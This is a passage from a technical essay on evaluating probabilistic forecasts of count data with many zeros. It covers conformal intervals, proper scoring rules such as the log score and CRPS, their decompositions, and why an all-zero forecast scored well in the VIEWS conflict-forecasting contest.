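|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Bin-conditional, 7 bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Quantile forest | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Negative binomial | 92% | 99% | 44% |
| Poisson | 90% | 99% | 32% |

The Poisson intervals had exactly the nominal coverage overall but missed two thirds of the months with deaths. The bin-conditional sets kept close to 90% coverage in all seven bins, while the coverage of most other methods fell steadily as the number of deaths rose. The exception was the quantile forest, which estimates quantiles directly from the trees. It covered every month without deaths, about 90% of the months in the middle bins and 80% of those in the highest.

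The bin-conditional sets were wider than those of the other methods, and widened further as the number of bins increased. To cover 90% of the worst months, the method has to allow for wars that the model did not predict, so even sets for low forecasts may have to include large counts. The sets also left out zero in 10% of the peaceful months. The quantile forest may therefore be the better choice for a user who can accept lower coverage in the worst months.

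Each bin also needs at least nine calibration cases, because with fewer the adjusted 90% threshold is infinite and the set has to include the whole bin. In a series with 99.6% zeros, it takes 2,250 periods on average to observe nine nonzero counts, so the method is practical for such data only if the forecaster pools many series.

### Should coverage be equal for every outcome?

Even an ideal forecaster's intervals should have unequal coverage when cases are sorted by outcome. Sorting puts the surprising outcomes together in the outer groups, and a 90% interval is supposed to miss some of them. Randahl and colleagues call it striking that the log-normal intervals had unequal coverage in the simulation, where the log-normal model was the correct one, but this result is expected.

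In the artificial series, the ideal interval from 0 to 6 covers every zero, 76% of the positive counts and none of the counts above six. Covering at least 90% of the positive counts would require extending the interval to 8, which raises the average interval score from 7.97 to 8.49. Requiring the same coverage in a separate bin for counts of seven or more would extend the interval to 10 and raise the score to 10.09.

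Coverage by outcome measures how often the interval would have included the death toll in months with severe violence. An aid agency that suffers most from unforeseen wars may reasonably accept wider intervals to improve this coverage. But when the agency has to act, it knows only the forecast, so it needs to know how often outcomes fall inside intervals like the one it has received. Judging any forecast only on the occasions when disaster struck is misleading, so low coverage in the highest bin is not evidence of miscalibration.

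A method published a year later allows coverage to be unequal in order to shorten the intervals. Li, Diaz-Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Powered Conformal Inference for Zero-inflated Outcomes*, first use a classifier to pick out the share $r$ of cases most likely to be zero, and give each of them a set containing only zero. If a share $\beta$ of those cases really are zero, the intervals for the others need a coverage of only

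$$\frac{0.9 - r\beta}{1-r}$$

to reach 90% overall. With $r=0.7$ and $\beta=0.98$, this is 71%.

Li and colleagues tested their method on hourly carbon monoxide readings from an Italian city, setting all readings below a threshold to zero. With 80% zeros, every method covered 90% of outcomes, but standard conformal intervals averaged 3.15 in length and theirs averaged 0.19. A method that guaranteed coverage separately for zeros and positive values averaged 1.73.

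Such short sets can miss many of the positive counts. With 80% zeros, a 90% coverage guarantee allows a forecaster to miss half of all positive outcomes. With 90% zeros or more, a set that always contains only zero satisfies the guarantee and has zero length, so minimising length subject to overall coverage leads to an all-zero forecast.

### When the order of the data matters

Exchangeability rarely holds in a time series. Wars last for months, so a random split can put one month of a war in the calibration set and the next in the test set. When a new war begins, a forecaster working in real time has no data from that war to calibrate on. Randahl and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They also report similar results from a single split in time order, with slightly low coverage in the tails, but one split is far weaker evidence than a thousand splits.

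The bin-conditional method has an advantage when the frequency of violence changes, because it needs exchangeability only within each bin. It can keep its coverage as wars become more common if the errors in each bin stay the same. In that case, a rise in the share of country-months with deaths from 13% to 30% would lower the overall coverage of the standard conformal intervals from 92% to about 84%, while the bin-conditional sets would still cover 90%. Neither method guarantees coverage if the model fails to predict a new kind of war, because the past errors are then smaller than the new ones.

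Sequential conformal methods update the intervals as outcomes arrive. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) implements several of them, including some that respond to recent hits and misses and some that allow for dependence between errors. It also tracks coverage, width and interval scores over time and by horizon, which can reveal a run of misses that is not visible in the overall average.

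Having many zeros causes problems for methods that adjust their prediction sets after misses. In a series with 99.6% zeros, a set containing only zero is right 99.6% of the time. To bring coverage down to exactly 90%, a method would have to exclude zero in at least 9.6% of periods, all of them periods without an event. A forecaster can avoid this by treating 90% as a minimum, but then the periods between events provide almost no information for adjusting the sets.

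## Which scoring rules suit counts with many zeros?

The interval score depends on only two quantiles of a forecast, and both can be zero. Other scores use the whole predictive distribution. Czado and colleagues proposed them for comparing count forecasts, and Kolassa (2016) applied them to daily sales in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*. These scores differ in how they treat zeros, and some rate the all-zero forecast highly.

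### Propriety

If the counts follow the distribution $g$ and a forecaster issues $f$, the expected penalty under a score $S$ is

$$S(f,g) = \sum_y g(y)\,S(f,y).$$

The score is proper if $S(g,g) \le S(f,g)$ for every $f$ and $g$, so that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $f=g$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Some works, such as *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treat scores as rewards instead of penalties, which reverses the signs.

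The linear score is intuitive but fails this test. It equals $f(y)$, the probability the forecaster gave to the count that occurred, so higher is better. In the artificial series, the ideal forecaster would average 0.647 per period and the all-zero forecaster 0.801. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the linear score encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely values. Wherever zero is the most likely count, it would favour an all-zero forecast over the true distribution. Hegre and colleagues mention the score as a possible experiment for future VIEWS evaluations.

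### Five proper scores for counts

The table lists five common scores as penalties, following *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules* (2021). Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the forecast, and $\lVert f\rVert^2 = \sum_k f(k)^2$ measures how concentrated the forecast is.

| Score | Penalty for the count $y$ | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\log f(y)$ | the probability of the observed count |
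| CRPS | $\sum_{k\ge0}\big(F(k)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le k\}\big)^2$ | the cumulative probability at every threshold |
| Quadratic | $-2f(y)+\lVert f\rVert^2$ | the probability of the observed count and the concentration |
| Spherical | $-f(y)/\lVert f\rVert$ | the same two quantities, combined differently |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | $(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2 + 2\log\sigma$ | the mean and variance |

The first four are strictly proper, though for the CRPS this holds only among forecasts with a finite mean. The Dawid-Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because two different distributions can have the same mean and variance.

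Only the CRPS fully rewards a forecast for being close to the observed count. If 120 people die, a forecaster who was certain of 119 deaths has a CRPS of 1, and one who was certain of none has a CRPS of 120. The two forecasters have the same quadratic score (1), spherical score (0) and log score (infinity).

The CRPS can also be written with two independent draws $X$ and $X'$ from the forecast:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|.$$

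If a forecast puts all its probability on one count, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, in the same units as the counts, such as deaths, sales or cases. The all-zero forecaster's CRPS is therefore the observed count.

The expected scores for the artificial series, with natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Forecaster | Log | CRPS | Quadratic | Spherical | Dawid-Sebastiani |
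|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.931 | 0.850 | −0.647 | −0.805 | 2.609 |
| Negative binomial | 1.110 | 0.876 | −0.610 | −0.787 | 2.609 |
| Poisson | 2.050 | 1.089 | −0.297 | −0.545 | 5.000 |
| All-zero | infinite | 1.000 | −0.603 | −0.801 | undefined |

Propriety ensures that no forecaster beats the ideal one in any column, but it does not determine the order of the others. The all-zero forecaster is last by the log score, third by the CRPS and the quadratic score, and second by the spherical score, where it trails the ideal forecaster by only 0.003. This fits the finding in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) that the spherical score favours errors towards too little uncertainty and the log score favours errors towards too much, while the other scores in the comparison favour neither. The spherical score is thus a poor choice when an evaluator worries about forecasters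 who ignore rare events.

The Dawid-Sebastiani score misses the negative binomial forecaster's errors, as it did in the calibration test. It is also undefined for the all-zero forecast, whose variance is zero.

Different proper scores can also rank real forecasts differently. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compares five models of the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the next seven days. The models covered 8,993 grid cells in Italy on 5,514 days, and the vast majority of the counts were zero. A model by Lombardi and Marzocchi had the best squared error, while a weighted average of three models had the best Poisson score, which is $x - y\log x$ for an expected count $x$ and an observed count $y$. Both scores are proper, but they use only the mean of the forecast.

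Squared error and the Poisson score can rank forecasts differently because they weight users' decision thresholds differently. A user might, for example, order an evacuation when the expected count exceeds some threshold $\theta$. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight, while the Poisson score weights each in proportion to $1/\theta$. Brehmer and colleagues note that practical thresholds for damaging earthquakes are very small, which is an argument for the Poisson score. More data would not necessarily make the rankings agree, because proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.

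### Splitting the log score at zero

For a positive count, the forecast probability is the probability of any event times the probability of that size given an event. Writing $f_+(y) = f(y)/(1-f(0))$ for the second factor and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log f(y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(0), & y=0,\\ -\log\big(1-f(0)\big) - \log f_+(y), & y\ge1. \end{cases}$$

The log score equals the log score of the zero-or-not forecast plus, in periods with events, the log score of the size forecast.

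| Forecaster | Zero or not | Size of events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Negative binomial | 0.54 | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| Poisson | 0.89 | 1.16 | 2.05 |

About three quarters of the negative binomial forecaster's excess over the ideal score comes from its conditional distribution for nonzero counts, which makes one the most likely value. The rest comes from its incorrect probability of zero.

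The split is especially useful for a hurdle model, whose two parts correspond to the two columns. A forecaster can choose the classifier by the first column and the model for positive counts by the second, and the combination will have the best total. A zero-inflated Poisson model doesn't separate this way, because its Poisson part also produces zeros.

The second column includes a penalty only in periods with events. In a series with 99.6% zeros, the many zeros can therefore make an average log score look precise even though it contains almost no evidence about event sizes.

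### The CRPS as a sum of Brier scores

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability for a yes-or-no event. Each term of the CRPS is the Brier score for the event that the count is at most $k$, and the first term judges the probability of zero:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \big(f(0)-\mathbf{1}\{y=0\}\big)^2 + \sum_{k\ge1}\big(F(k)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le k\}\big)^2.$$

Brehmer and colleagues print this sum with the threshold $k=y$ on the wrong side, so their version would give a penalty of 1 to a forecast that put all its probability on the observed count.

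| Forecaster | Threshold 0 | Higher thresholds | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.159 | 0.691 | 0.850 |
| Negative binomial | 0.177 | 0.699 | 0.876 |
| Poisson | 0.347 | 0.742 | 1.089 |
| All-zero | 0.199 | 0.801 | 1.000 |

The table shows why the all-zero forecast can beat a Poisson forecast with the correct mean. At higher thresholds, the Poisson forecast scores 0.059 better because it allows for some events. But it gives a 63% chance of at least one event when the true chance is 20%, so at threshold zero it scores 0.148 worse than the all-zero forecast, which gives a 0% chance.

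In a period when the count is 0, the Poisson forecaster has a CRPS of 0.48 and the all-zero forecaster has 0. When the count is 5, their scores are 3.48 and 5. The Poisson forecaster therefore does about 1.5 better in a period with a count of 5, but about 0.5 worse in each of the four empty periods that accompany it on average. Its correct mean doesn't help, because it gets that mean by spreading probability over counts of one, two and three, which are rare in this series.

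For the negative binomial forecaster, about two thirds of the excess CRPS comes from threshold zero, whereas most of the excess log score comes from event sizes. The splits differ because every cumulative probability $F(k)$ includes $f(0)$, so an error in the probability of zero carries over to higher thresholds unless another error cancels it. Here the forecast probability is 0.133 too low for a count of zero and 0.127 too high for a count of one, so the errors almost cancel at threshold one. The log split is therefore the better choice for separating errors about whether an event happens from errors about its size.

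The CRPS term for threshold zero can never exceed 1, while the rest of the score can be nearly as large as the count, so the term's share of the CRPS depends on how large the counts are. In the VIEWS data for 2018 to 2023, Hegre and colleagues report an average CRPS of 56.84 for the all-zero forecast, which equals the average number of deaths per country-month. Even if a fifth of the country-months had deaths, threshold zero would contribute only 0.2 to that average. A team could therefore greatly improve its probabilities of peace with almost no effect on its average CRPS, so an evaluator who cares about those probabilities should report the threshold-zero term separately.

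### Brier or log score for the probability of zero?

The first term of each split scores the same yes-or-no forecast, but the two penalties differ greatly when events are rare. If the true chance of an event is 0.4%, forecasting 0.04% instead raises the expected Brier score by only 0.3% but the expected log score by 22%.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a general result that explains the difference. If a precaution costs a fraction $q$ of the loss it would prevent, a user should take it when the probability of the event is above $q$. Any proper score for yes-or-no forecasts is a weighted average of the losses that users with different values of $q$ incur by following the forecast. The Brier score weights all values of $q$ equally, and the log score weights them in proportion to $1/(q(1-q))$, which is very large near 0 and 1.

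Underestimating a 0.4% risk tenfold misleads only users whose $q$ lies between 0.04% and 0.4%. This interval is a tiny part of the range from 0 to 1, so the Brier score hardly changes. But a relief agency that can cheaply move supplies before a possible massacre may well have a $q$ in this interval. For that agency, the log score is the better measure.

### Two forecasts and two outcomes

Hegre and colleagues illustrate the CRPS with two forecasts, each used unchanged for two months. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. The second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. Nobody dies in one month, and 101 people die in the other.

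When nobody dies, the first forecast has an error of 0.1 at each of the 101 thresholds from 0 to 100, so its squared errors sum to $101 \times 0.1^2 = 1.01$. When 101 people die, its error at each of these thresholds is 0.9, and the sum is $101 \times 0.9^2 = 81.81$. The second forecast has an error of 0.5 at each of the 120 thresholds from 0 to 119, whichever outcome occurs, so its squared errors sum to $120 \times 0.5^2 = 30$.

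| Forecast | No deaths | 101 deaths | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% none, 10% 101 deaths | 1.01 | 81.81 | 41.41 |
| 50% none, 50% 120 deaths | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The second forecast scores better, even though it gave the actual death toll zero probability and the first gave it 10%, because half of the months in the example are violent. If a share $q$ of months had 101 deaths and the rest none, the first forecast's mean CRPS would be $1.01 + 80.8q$, which is below 30 whenever $q$ is less than about 36%. Conflict data have far fewer violent months than that, so the first forecast would normally score better.

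### The log score when a forecast is a set of draws

With the log score, the second forecast gets an infinite penalty in the violent month. This is a constant problem when forecasts consist of random draws because, as Held and Meyer note, the score is infinite whenever no draw equals the observed count. A thousand draws from an excellent forecast of war deaths might easily include 1,204 and 1,209 but not the observed 1,207.

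VIEWS therefore uses a binned and adjusted log score as a secondary measure. Hegre and colleagues sort the counts into eleven bins. Zero has a bin of its own, the next nine end at 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 deaths, and the last holds everything higher. They then add one artificial draw to every bin. If $n_b$ of a team's 1,000 draws fall in the bin that contains the outcome, the penalty is

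$$-\log\frac{n_b+1}{1011}.$$

The second forecast's draws of 120 are in the same bin as the 101 deaths, so its penalty in the violent month is $-\ln(501/1011) = 0.70$. An empty bin would have given 6.92, the largest possible penalty. Averaged over both months, the second forecast scores 0.70 and the first 1.21, so the forecast that had an infinite penalty without binning is now the better one. This result is fragile, however. If 100 people had died instead of 101, the outcome would have been in the next bin down and both forecasts would have received 6.92, including the one that had predicted 101.

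The binning and the artificial draws each weaken propriety. With bins alone, the score is still proper for the bin probabilities, as Hegre and colleagues say, but it ignores how a forecaster distributes probability within a bin. The artificial draws make it improper even for the bins. They pull every forecast towards equal probabilities, so a forecaster can improve the expected score by exaggerating in the opposite direction. A forecaster maximizes the expected score by submitting no draws in bins with a true probability below about one in a thousand. For example, if a country has a one-in-2,000 chance of a month with more than 1,000 deaths and otherwise will have none, the submission with the best expected score consists of 1,000 zeros.

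The adjustment can also change rankings. If each forecaster of the artificial series submitted 1,000 draws in exact proportion to its probabilities, the expected scores would be 0.71 for the ideal forecaster, 0.87 for the negative binomial, 1.38 for the all-zero and 1.57 for the Poisson. The all-zero forecaster, whose ordinary log score is infinite, scores better than the Poisson because the penalty for missing an event is capped at 6.92 and events occur in only a fifth of the periods.

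The base of the logarithm also causes confusion. Hegre and colleagues define the ordinary log score with base 2, but their worked values of 0.702 and 6.92 use natural logarithms. Their results for the benchmark forecasts seem to use base 2. The all-zero benchmark averages 1.59 at the country level, which would mean that deaths occurred in about 16% of country-months if the base is 2, and in about 23% if the logarithm is natural. About 13% of all country-months in their data have deaths, so base 2 is much more plausible. The base does not affect rankings, but a base-2 score cannot be compared directly with a natural one. Multiplying a base-2 score by 0.693 converts it to natural units.

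The CRPS needs no bins, though it too depends on the number of draws. The VIEWS organisers treat a team's draws as its entire forecast distribution. This makes the expected CRPS of $m$ independent draws higher than that of the distribution they came from, by $E|X-X'|/(2m)$. For the ideal forecaster of the artificial series, the increase is $0.850/m$. With 1,000 draws it is negligible, but with 15, the minimum that VIEWS accepted, it is 0.057, more than twice the gap between the ideal and negative binomial forecasters. Copying the 15 draws until there are 1,000 does not help. Waghmare and Ziegel give an estimate without this bias for independent draws:

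$$\frac1m\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}|x_i-x_j|.$$

Submitting few draws doesn't worsen an all-zero forecaster's score, because its draws are all the same. The biased version therefore gives it a small advantage over an honest forecaster who submits the same small number of draws.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average score does not reveal why one forecaster did better than another. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average Brier score into the same three parts as the interval score, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel, who cite Bröcker's work of 2009, the same split applies to proper scores in general. It uses two reference forecasts. The recalibrated forecast is the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster said the same thing, and the constant forecast is the overall distribution of outcomes. If $\bar S$, $\bar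 S_c$ and $\bar S_r$ are the average scores of the original, recalibrated and constant forecasts, then

$$\bar S = \underbrace{(\bar S-\bar S_c)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\bar S_r-\bar S_c)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar S_r}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

In the artificial series, the uncertainty component of the CRPS is 0.850 for every forecaster. The other three forecasters who never change their forecast have no discrimination, so their scores exceed 0.850 only by their miscalibration, which is 0.026 for the negative binomial, 0.150 for the all-zero and 0.239 for the Poisson. The informed forecaster, who knows which periods have extra zeros, has no miscalibration, and a discrimination of 0.601 lowers its CRPS to 0.249. This gain is 23 times as large as the negative binomial forecaster's loss from using the wrong distribution. In a series like this one, predicting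 when events will happen improves the score far more than refining the shape of a constant forecast.

The eight forecasts used earlier to illustrate the CORP reliability diagram show the calculation on data. Their probabilities of an event ranged from 0.02 to 0.60, and three events occurred. The average Brier score is 0.218. Replacing the forecasts with the CORP frequencies lowers it to 0.146, while a constant forecast of 3/8 gives 0.234. The split is therefore

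$$0.218 = 0.072 - 0.089 + 0.234.$$

The forecasts contained useful information, but poor calibration offset most of its benefit. Because there were only eight observations, the recalibrated forecasts fit them too closely, which inflates the estimates of both miscalibration and discrimination.

This overfitting is much worse for full distributions. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to split the average CRPS. The most direct one, by Candille and Talagrand, recalibrates each forecast using only the occasions when the forecaster issued the same distribution. In practice, the forecasts usually all differ, so each recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on the outcome that followed and scores zero. The whole CRPS then counts as miscalibration, whatever the quality of the forecasts. A widely used alternative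 by Hersbach can produce negative components, which are hard to interpret.

Another approach splits the Brier score at each threshold with the CORP method and adds up the results. This is useful for counts with many zeros because it gives the probability of zero its own miscalibration and discrimination terms. Arnold and colleagues object that it examines one threshold at a time rather than the whole forecast. In the long run, its miscalibration is zero for any threshold-calibrated forecaster, even one who is not auto-calibrated.

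They instead propose isotonic distributional regression, which recalibrates whole distributions on the assumption that outcomes tend to be larger when the forecast distribution is larger. One distribution is larger than another if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every threshold. The three components are never negative, and they measure a form of calibration closer to auto-calibration than the form measured by the threshold method.

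Zeros and rare large counts can weaken that assumption, because many forecasts can't be ordered. For example, a forecast with a 60% chance of two deaths gives a higher probability of at least one death than a forecast with a 1% chance of 120 deaths, but a lower probability of at least ten. The regression places no constraint on such a pair. If no two forecasts could be ordered, it would fit every outcome perfectly, like the method of Candille and Talagrand. An evaluator should therefore check how many pairs of forecasts can be ordered before trusting the result.

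The log score has the same three-part split, but the parts may be infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports an infinite average log score and infinite miscalibration for one set of solar flare forecasts. The same happens to the all-zero forecast after the first event. The split then cannot show whether the forecaster gave zero probability to one outcome that occurred or to a hundred.

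### Local or distance-sensitive scores?

A local score depends only on the probability of the count that occurred. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that the log score is essentially the only proper local score when there are more than two possible outcomes. With two outcomes, every score is local, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. The dispute is therefore about how to judge the forecast sizes of events, and does not affect the zero-or-not part of a forecast.

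Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Hegre and colleagues cite a similar argument by Du, who considers it unfortunate that the CRPS depends on probabilities far from the outcome. Du recommends adding a local score. In Hegre and colleagues' own example, the forecast with the better CRPS gave zero probability to the actual death toll, which supports Du's argument.

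The CRPS can also be insensitive to how a forecaster treats extreme events. If a count of 120 occurred in the artificial series, the Poisson and negative binomial forecasters would have CRPS values of 118.5 and 118.2. These values are close because both forecasters expected about one event and, at most thresholds, were almost certain that the count would be lower. Their log scores would differ much more, at 459 and 32, because the negative binomial distribution gives such a count a vastly higher, though still tiny, probability.

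Whether the CRPS is less sensitive to extreme observations than the log score depends on the tail of the forecast, although Held and Meyer repeat the common view that it is. For large counts, the CRPS rises by about 1 with each extra event. The log score rises by an ever larger amount under a Poisson forecast, but by only about 0.22 under this negative binomial. With a heavy-tailed forecast, a single war can therefore dominate the average CRPS but have a modest effect on the average log score.

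Gneiting and Raftery find Bernardo's argument debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have deliberately developed scores that are sensitive to distance. A relief agency would probably agree with them, since a nearly correct forecast is almost as useful to it as an exact one. Requiring exact agreement is also questionable when the recorded death toll is itself an estimate, as it is in the VIEWS data. The log score's bins are meant to address this, but they introduce the arbitrary boundary between 100 and 101 deaths.

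The choice of scoring rule can change which forecast ranks higher. One VIEWS benchmark assumes that each country's last observed death toll will continue, with Poisson variation around it. Over 2018 to 2023 its average CRPS was 158.16, far worse than the all-zero forecast's 56.84, but its binned log score was better, at 1.14 against 1.59. The benchmark's high CRPS came mostly from 2023, when it averaged 678.96. Hegre and colleagues attribute the benchmark's poor results from 2021 to 2023 to new wars, but those can't explain the 2023 figure. Deaths averaged only 53.54 per country-month that year, so the all-zero forecast would have had an average CRPS of 53.54. To score 678.96, the benchmark must have predicted at least 625 deaths per country-month on average.

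The CRPS shows how serious this overprediction was, while the binned log score shows that the benchmark was still better at identifying which countries would have deaths and roughly how many. Reporting only one of the two scores would misrepresent the benchmark's performance.

If the forecasts are complete probability mass functions, the log score and its split at zero provide the most direct evidence about zeros and event sizes. If they are draws, the CRPS is easier to justify as the main measure than a binned log score, as long as the evaluator reports the probability of zero separately. If the forecast serves one particular decision, the evaluator may need neither the log score nor the CRPS. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that any decision problem generates its own proper score, which is the loss a user suffers by making the best decision according to the forecast.

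## Why can a forecast of nothing but zeros score well?

In the VIEWS contest, the all-zero forecast beat the Poisson benchmark on average CRPS at the country level, and few forecasts beat the all-zero forecast on a fine grid of map cells. The true distribution must beat it in the long run because the CRPS is proper, but the margin is small when events are rare. Most of every forecaster's score also comes from a few enormous death tolls.

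### The contest and its benchmarks

Conflict researchers long judged their models by the errors of single-number forecasts. In *Evaluating forecasts of political conflict dynamics* (2014), Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt made an early case for evaluating whole distributions, arguing that such errors are a poor guide to calibration and sharpness. An earlier VIEWS contest still asked for single numbers, and a forecast of no change beat most entries.

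For the 2023/24 contest, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts as random draws. Teams could forecast deaths by country for the whole world, by grid cell for Africa and the Middle East, or both. The grid has 13,110 cells, each about 55 kilometres across near the equator. According to Hegre and colleagues, 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months have no deaths.

The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks. Besides the all-zero forecast and the Poisson distribution around the last observed count, they used two benchmarks built from past death tolls. One treats a country's last 12 monthly counts as equally likely outcomes. The other gives every country the same forecast, drawn from 20 years of records for all countries. The table gives their average scores by country (lower is better).

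| Benchmark | CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS, 2018–2022 | Binned log score, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months | 49.36 | 49.16 | 0.65 |
| Worldwide record | 56.17 | 56.87 | 1.14 |
| All-zero | 56.84 | 57.50 | 1.59 |
| Poisson at last value | 158.16 | 54.00 | 1.14 |

The Poisson benchmark comes last over six years but would come second without 2023. In 2022, the all-zero forecast had a better CRPS than the past-12-months benchmark (120.97 against 124.00), although its binned log score was more than twice as high.

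On the grid, the all-zero forecast's average CRPS was 0.45, compared with 0.51 for the benchmark based on the past 12 months and 2.15 for the Poisson benchmark. A version of the 12-month benchmark that adds the histories of neighbouring cells also scored 0.45, and it did slightly better than the all-zero forecast on the other two measures, the binned log score and the interval score.

### The forecasts for 2024–25

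A simple benchmark also did well on months that were still in the future when the teams submitted their forecasts. PRIO, the Oslo research institute that launched the contest, reported that the past-12-months benchmark led both the country and the grid rankings as of February 2025. The organisers did not use this benchmark to score the teams because they had added it after the contest began, on the advice of their scoring committee. One team, Drauz and Becker, had used the same idea from the start.

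In the country-level forecasts, the closest competitors in February were a Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius and a negative binomial model by Brandt. On the grid, they were tree-based models from the Center for Crisis Early Warning in Munich. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models ranked first among all contributions on the grid in the organisers' evaluation of the live forecasts. This ranking of contributions does not show whether the models also beat the benchmarks.

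Hegre and colleagues planned a second article for autumn 2025 that would fully evaluate the entries. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a funder, records that the contest ended with a closing event in 2025. It refers readers to a public leaderboard for the results and to the joint article that describes the contest's design.

Even a complete ranking for the live year would depend heavily on a few wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another forecasting model, counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, more than three times as many as in any other country. Those deaths would add about 25 to the all-zero forecaster's country-level average CRPS. The paper's counts may include more kinds of violence than the contest's, since Mexico ranks sixth with 10,029 deaths.

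### How much can the truth gain over zero?

The all-zero forecaster's CRPS equals the observed count, so its long-run average is the mean count. If $G$ is the true cumulative distribution, this mean can be written as the sum of $1-G(k)$ over all thresholds $k$. The ideal forecaster's expected CRPS is the sum of $G(k)(1-G(k))$. The difference is the ideal forecaster's gain:

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\big(1-G(k)\big) - \sum_{k\ge0}G(k)\big(1-G(k)\big) = \sum_{k\ge0}\big(1-G(k)\big)^2.$$

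Here $1-G(k)$ is the probability of a count above $k$, which is never larger than the probability of any event at all, $1-G(0)$. Dividing the gain by the all-zero forecaster's score therefore gives

$$\frac{\sum_k (1-G(k))^2}{\sum_k (1-G(k))} \le 1-G(0).$$

The ideal forecaster's percentage improvement over the all-zero forecaster cannot exceed the probability of an event. If a cell has a 0.4% chance of violence each month, a forecaster who knows that chance and the distribution of death tolls exactly can improve on the all-zero forecaster's expected CRPS by at most 0.4%. In the artificial series, where events occur in 19.9% of periods, the ideal forecaster improves on the all-zero forecaster by 15%.

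When the probabilities differ between places, the limit is their average, weighted by each place's expected number of deaths. A forecaster can therefore gain much only by identifying the places and months where violence is likely, such as those in the middle of a war. The informed forecaster of the artificial series, who knows which periods have extra zeros, improves on the all-zero forecast by 75%.

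The gain is also easy to lose. Suppose a cell has a probability $p$ of $n$ deaths and otherwise has none, and a forecaster gives the $n$ deaths a probability of $q$. The expected CRPS is

$$n\,(p - 2pq + q^2),$$

which is below the all-zero forecaster's $np$ only if $q$ is less than $2p$. A forecaster who overstates a risk more than twofold therefore scores worse than one who rules it out. With a true chance of 0.4% and 100 deaths, the expected CRPS is 0.398 for the correct forecast, 0.400 for the all-zero forecast and 0.402 for a forecast of 1%. In a case like this, the reward for honesty is less than half a percent.

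### A year's score can depend on one cell

Because the CRPS is roughly proportional to the size of an unforeseen event, a single large count can outweigh thousands of smaller ones. Mittermaier and colleagues report that the all-zero forecast for 2021 had an average squared error of 81,845 and an average absolute error of 0.94 on the grid. Since the forecast is always zero, these are the averages of the squared counts and of the counts themselves. Their ratio cannot exceed the largest count, so some cell must have recorded at least about 87,000 deaths in a single month, out of about 148,000 across the whole grid that year.

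The same calculation explains why the Poisson benchmark did so badly in 2023. On the grid, its single-number forecasts had an average squared error of 1,134,237 and an average absolute error of 9.78, so its largest error was at least 116,000 deaths. The whole grid averaged only about 2,900 deaths a month in 2023, so this error must have been an overprediction. The benchmark repeats the last count available to forecasters, which for 2023 was the October 2022 count. One cell must therefore have recorded around 116,000 deaths or more that month, about two thirds of the grid's total for 2022.

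This cell is probably in Ethiopia, because Hegre and colleagues attribute nine of the ten highest CRPS values by country to Ethiopia and Ukraine, and the grid does not cover Ukraine. A death toll this large in one small cell and one month may be an estimate for a longer campaign that the data coders had to assign to a single place and date. In the country forecasts, repeating this toll every month would account for about 600 of the Poisson benchmark's CRPS of 679 in 2023.

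Hegre and colleagues write that deaths fell from 2021 to 2022, but the average CRPS of their all-zero benchmark rose from 87.34 to 120.97, which means that recorded deaths per country-month rose by 39%.

The October 2022 count affected the other benchmarks for 2023. The past-12-months benchmark included it among its 12 draws and scored 0.52 on the grid, against 0.22 for the all-zero forecast. The version with neighbouring cells scored 0.25. It uses the same count in nine cells but gives it one ninth of the probability in each. When an event does not occur, the CRPS penalty is proportional to the square of its forecast probability, so the total penalty across the nine cells is one ninth as large.

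A forecaster could have exploited the one large count of 2022 by submitting zeros for every cell except the one where it occurred, and giving that cell a 1% chance of 116,000 deaths in every month. The average CRPS would have been about 1.124, better than that of any benchmark or any of the three models that Mittermaier and colleagues tested. A ranking based on the CRPS for that year alone is a very weak measure of skill in the other 13,109 cells.

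### A hurdle model against the all-zero forecast

Mittermaier and colleagues built hurdle models for the grid, with a separate model for each horizon from 3 to 14 months. Each combines a classifier for whether anyone dies with a model for the death toll, and both parts use decision trees. If the classifier gives a 7% chance that anyone dies, 70 of the forecast's 1,000 draws come from the death-toll model and the other 930 are zeros. The classifier never gives a probability of exactly zero, so no cell gets an all-zero forecast.

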